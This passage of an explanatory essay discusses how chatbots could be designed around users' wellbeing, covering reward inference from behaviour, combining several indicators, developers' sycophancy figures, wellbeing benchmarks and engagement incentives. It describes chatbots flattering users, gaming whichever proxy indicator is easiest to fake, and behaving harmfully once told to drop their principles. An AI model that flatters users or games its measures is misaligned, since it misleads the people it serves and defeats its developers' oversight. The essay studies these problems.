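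The drawback is excessive caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. In the chatbot example, if long sessions help a housebound user, stopping early loses her 40 points. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. A chatbot's developer could likewise be asked about hour-long sessions.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate objective for each of several environments. The system then combines these objectives as evidence of one underlying goal. A developer could write one objective for homework help and another for conversations at night, which may be easier than writing one that suits both.

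The method also assumes that designers make simple, unbiased mistakes. A company that leaves sleep out of its objective because tired users watch more advertisements has made no mistake by its own standards. A system that correctly inferred the company's intentions would therefore learn to serve the company's interests.

### When the model of people is wrong

A system could learn about wellbeing directly from users' behavior, but it would need a model of how that behavior relates to what they want. Suppose a woman stays on an app past midnight on nine nights out of ten. The formula that reward models use for comparisons would then estimate that staying is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points more to her than sleeping. But if habit alone adds 3 points in favor of staying, sleeping is really worth 0.8 points more to her. Recording another thousand nights would make the estimate more precise without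 correcting this error.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a system inferred people's goals from their behavior. When the system knew which kind of irrationality it was dealing with, irrational behavior sometimes made goals harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming that people were roughly rational made inference far less accurate than the irrationality itself did.

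Mistakes about what options people had can be just as serious. A man may talk to a chatbot at two in the morning because nobody else is awake. If the system assumes he could have called a friend, it will infer that he prefers chatbots to friends. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, this kind of error can make the system infer the opposite of the person's true goal.

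In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that a small error in the model of human behavior can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. But they constructed those small errors to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If they are right, psychologists can make systems that infer goals from behavior safer by improving the model without perfecting it.

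*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the same general idea to assistants that help a person while still learning her goal, as in Russell's proposal. Such an assistant has no reason to deceive her for a better rating, because its objective is her goal, not her feedback. The paper shows that such problems can be solved in a fairly complex building game. However, the assistant still needs a model that predicts how people respond to it, and a finished building is a much clearer goal than a good life.

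### Several indicators at once

Using several measures makes it harder for a system to succeed by exploiting the flaws of one. If a score averages $n$ indicators whose errors each have variance $s$ and correlate with one another at $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$s\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

In the meditation app example, half of the winner's apparent gain was real when $s = 1$. Averaging ten indicators with independent errors would raise that share to 91 percent. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the share would be only 65 percent, and even a thousand indicators wouldn't raise it above 67 percent. Survey answers, return visits and ratings may well share errors, because a flattering chatbot could raise all of them.

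Agreement between indicators in old data is weak evidence that both are right. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but lava registered as the destination on one and as grass on the other. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor headed for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went to a destination that both sensors identified as such. A developer could likewise treat a mismatch between a user's ratings and her sleep as a reason to look closer.

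How a company combines its indicators matters too. Suppose it rates three versions of an app from 0 to 10 on survey answers, sleep and time with friends:

| Version | Survey | Sleep | Friends | Sum | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Absorbing | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Uneven | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 5 | 7.4 |

The sum favors the absorbing version over the balanced one because gains in survey answers and sleep outweigh the lost time with friends. Judging each version by its lowest score prevents that trade, but it also ranks the balanced version above the uneven one, even though many people would prefer the uneven one. The geometric mean avoids both problems in this example. Under any of these rules, the system can still game whichever indicator is easiest to fake, for instance by counting group chats as time with friends.

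Setting a minimum for each indicator would also rule out the absorbing version, but Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the problem from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that a single objective can work when it has to cover several goals that can't be reduced to one another. Developers can keep the indicators separate and let people decide the hard cases, but training still needs a single score.

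### What chatbot developers have done since 2025

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. People can also return out of habit.

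Developers have reported more progress on sycophancy. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, the companies made these claims about their own models:

| Company | Claim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-5 |
| Google | It trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs |
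| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and Opus 4.8 less often still |

OpenAI's figures come from prompts it wrote to provoke sycophancy, so they don't show how often users receive sycophantic replies. Anthropic instead sampled a million real conversations with its chatbot Claude and found sycophancy most often where people sought relationship advice. For example, Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic then used these findings in training.

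These are improvements by the companies' own measures, and a sycophancy score is another proxy. A model could lower it by disagreeing more often, whether or not the user is wrong. Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study of sycophantic advice, says that a model can't determine which parts of a user's account are false. A lower score also doesn't show that users became better off. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard pre-release tests. This is closer to wellbeing, but the tests still score the model's replies, not what happens to users.

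Public wellbeing benchmarks also measure a chatbot's replies rather than its effect on users' lives. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) scores models' answers in seven areas, including relationships, health and meaning, and combines the scores with a geometric mean so that a model can't make up for neglecting one area by doing well in the others. HumaneBench (2025) uses other AI models to judge whether a chatbot's replies follow principles such as respecting users' attention and autonomy. It also tests chatbots after instructing them to disregard those principles, and most of the models it tested then behaved harmfully. Such tests can expose a chatbot that discourages a lonely user from seeing friends, but they can't show whether a chatbot that passes leaves her less lonely a year later. A developer that trained on the benchmark would also reward its model for sounding caring to the judges.

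### Where the money pulls the other way

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. It also replaced GPT-4o with the new model, but so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It has since discontinued GPT-4o. Some of the users who complained may have had good reasons for preferring GPT-4o, but the episode shows that customers can pressure a company to bring back a model known for flattery.

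Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association argues that companies will keep designing chatbots to hold people's attention because engagement is the business model. This argument is too sweeping for a company whose customers pay for finished work, since an assistant that wastes their time gives them a reason to leave. It fits companion apps much better, because their product is the conversation.

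YouTube and Facebook had a commercial reason to rank clickbait lower because it eventually drove people away. If a lonely user comes back every night because a chatbot has replaced her friends, the company that runs the chatbot has no such reason to change it. Even in a trial that ran for years, her continued use would look like a success.
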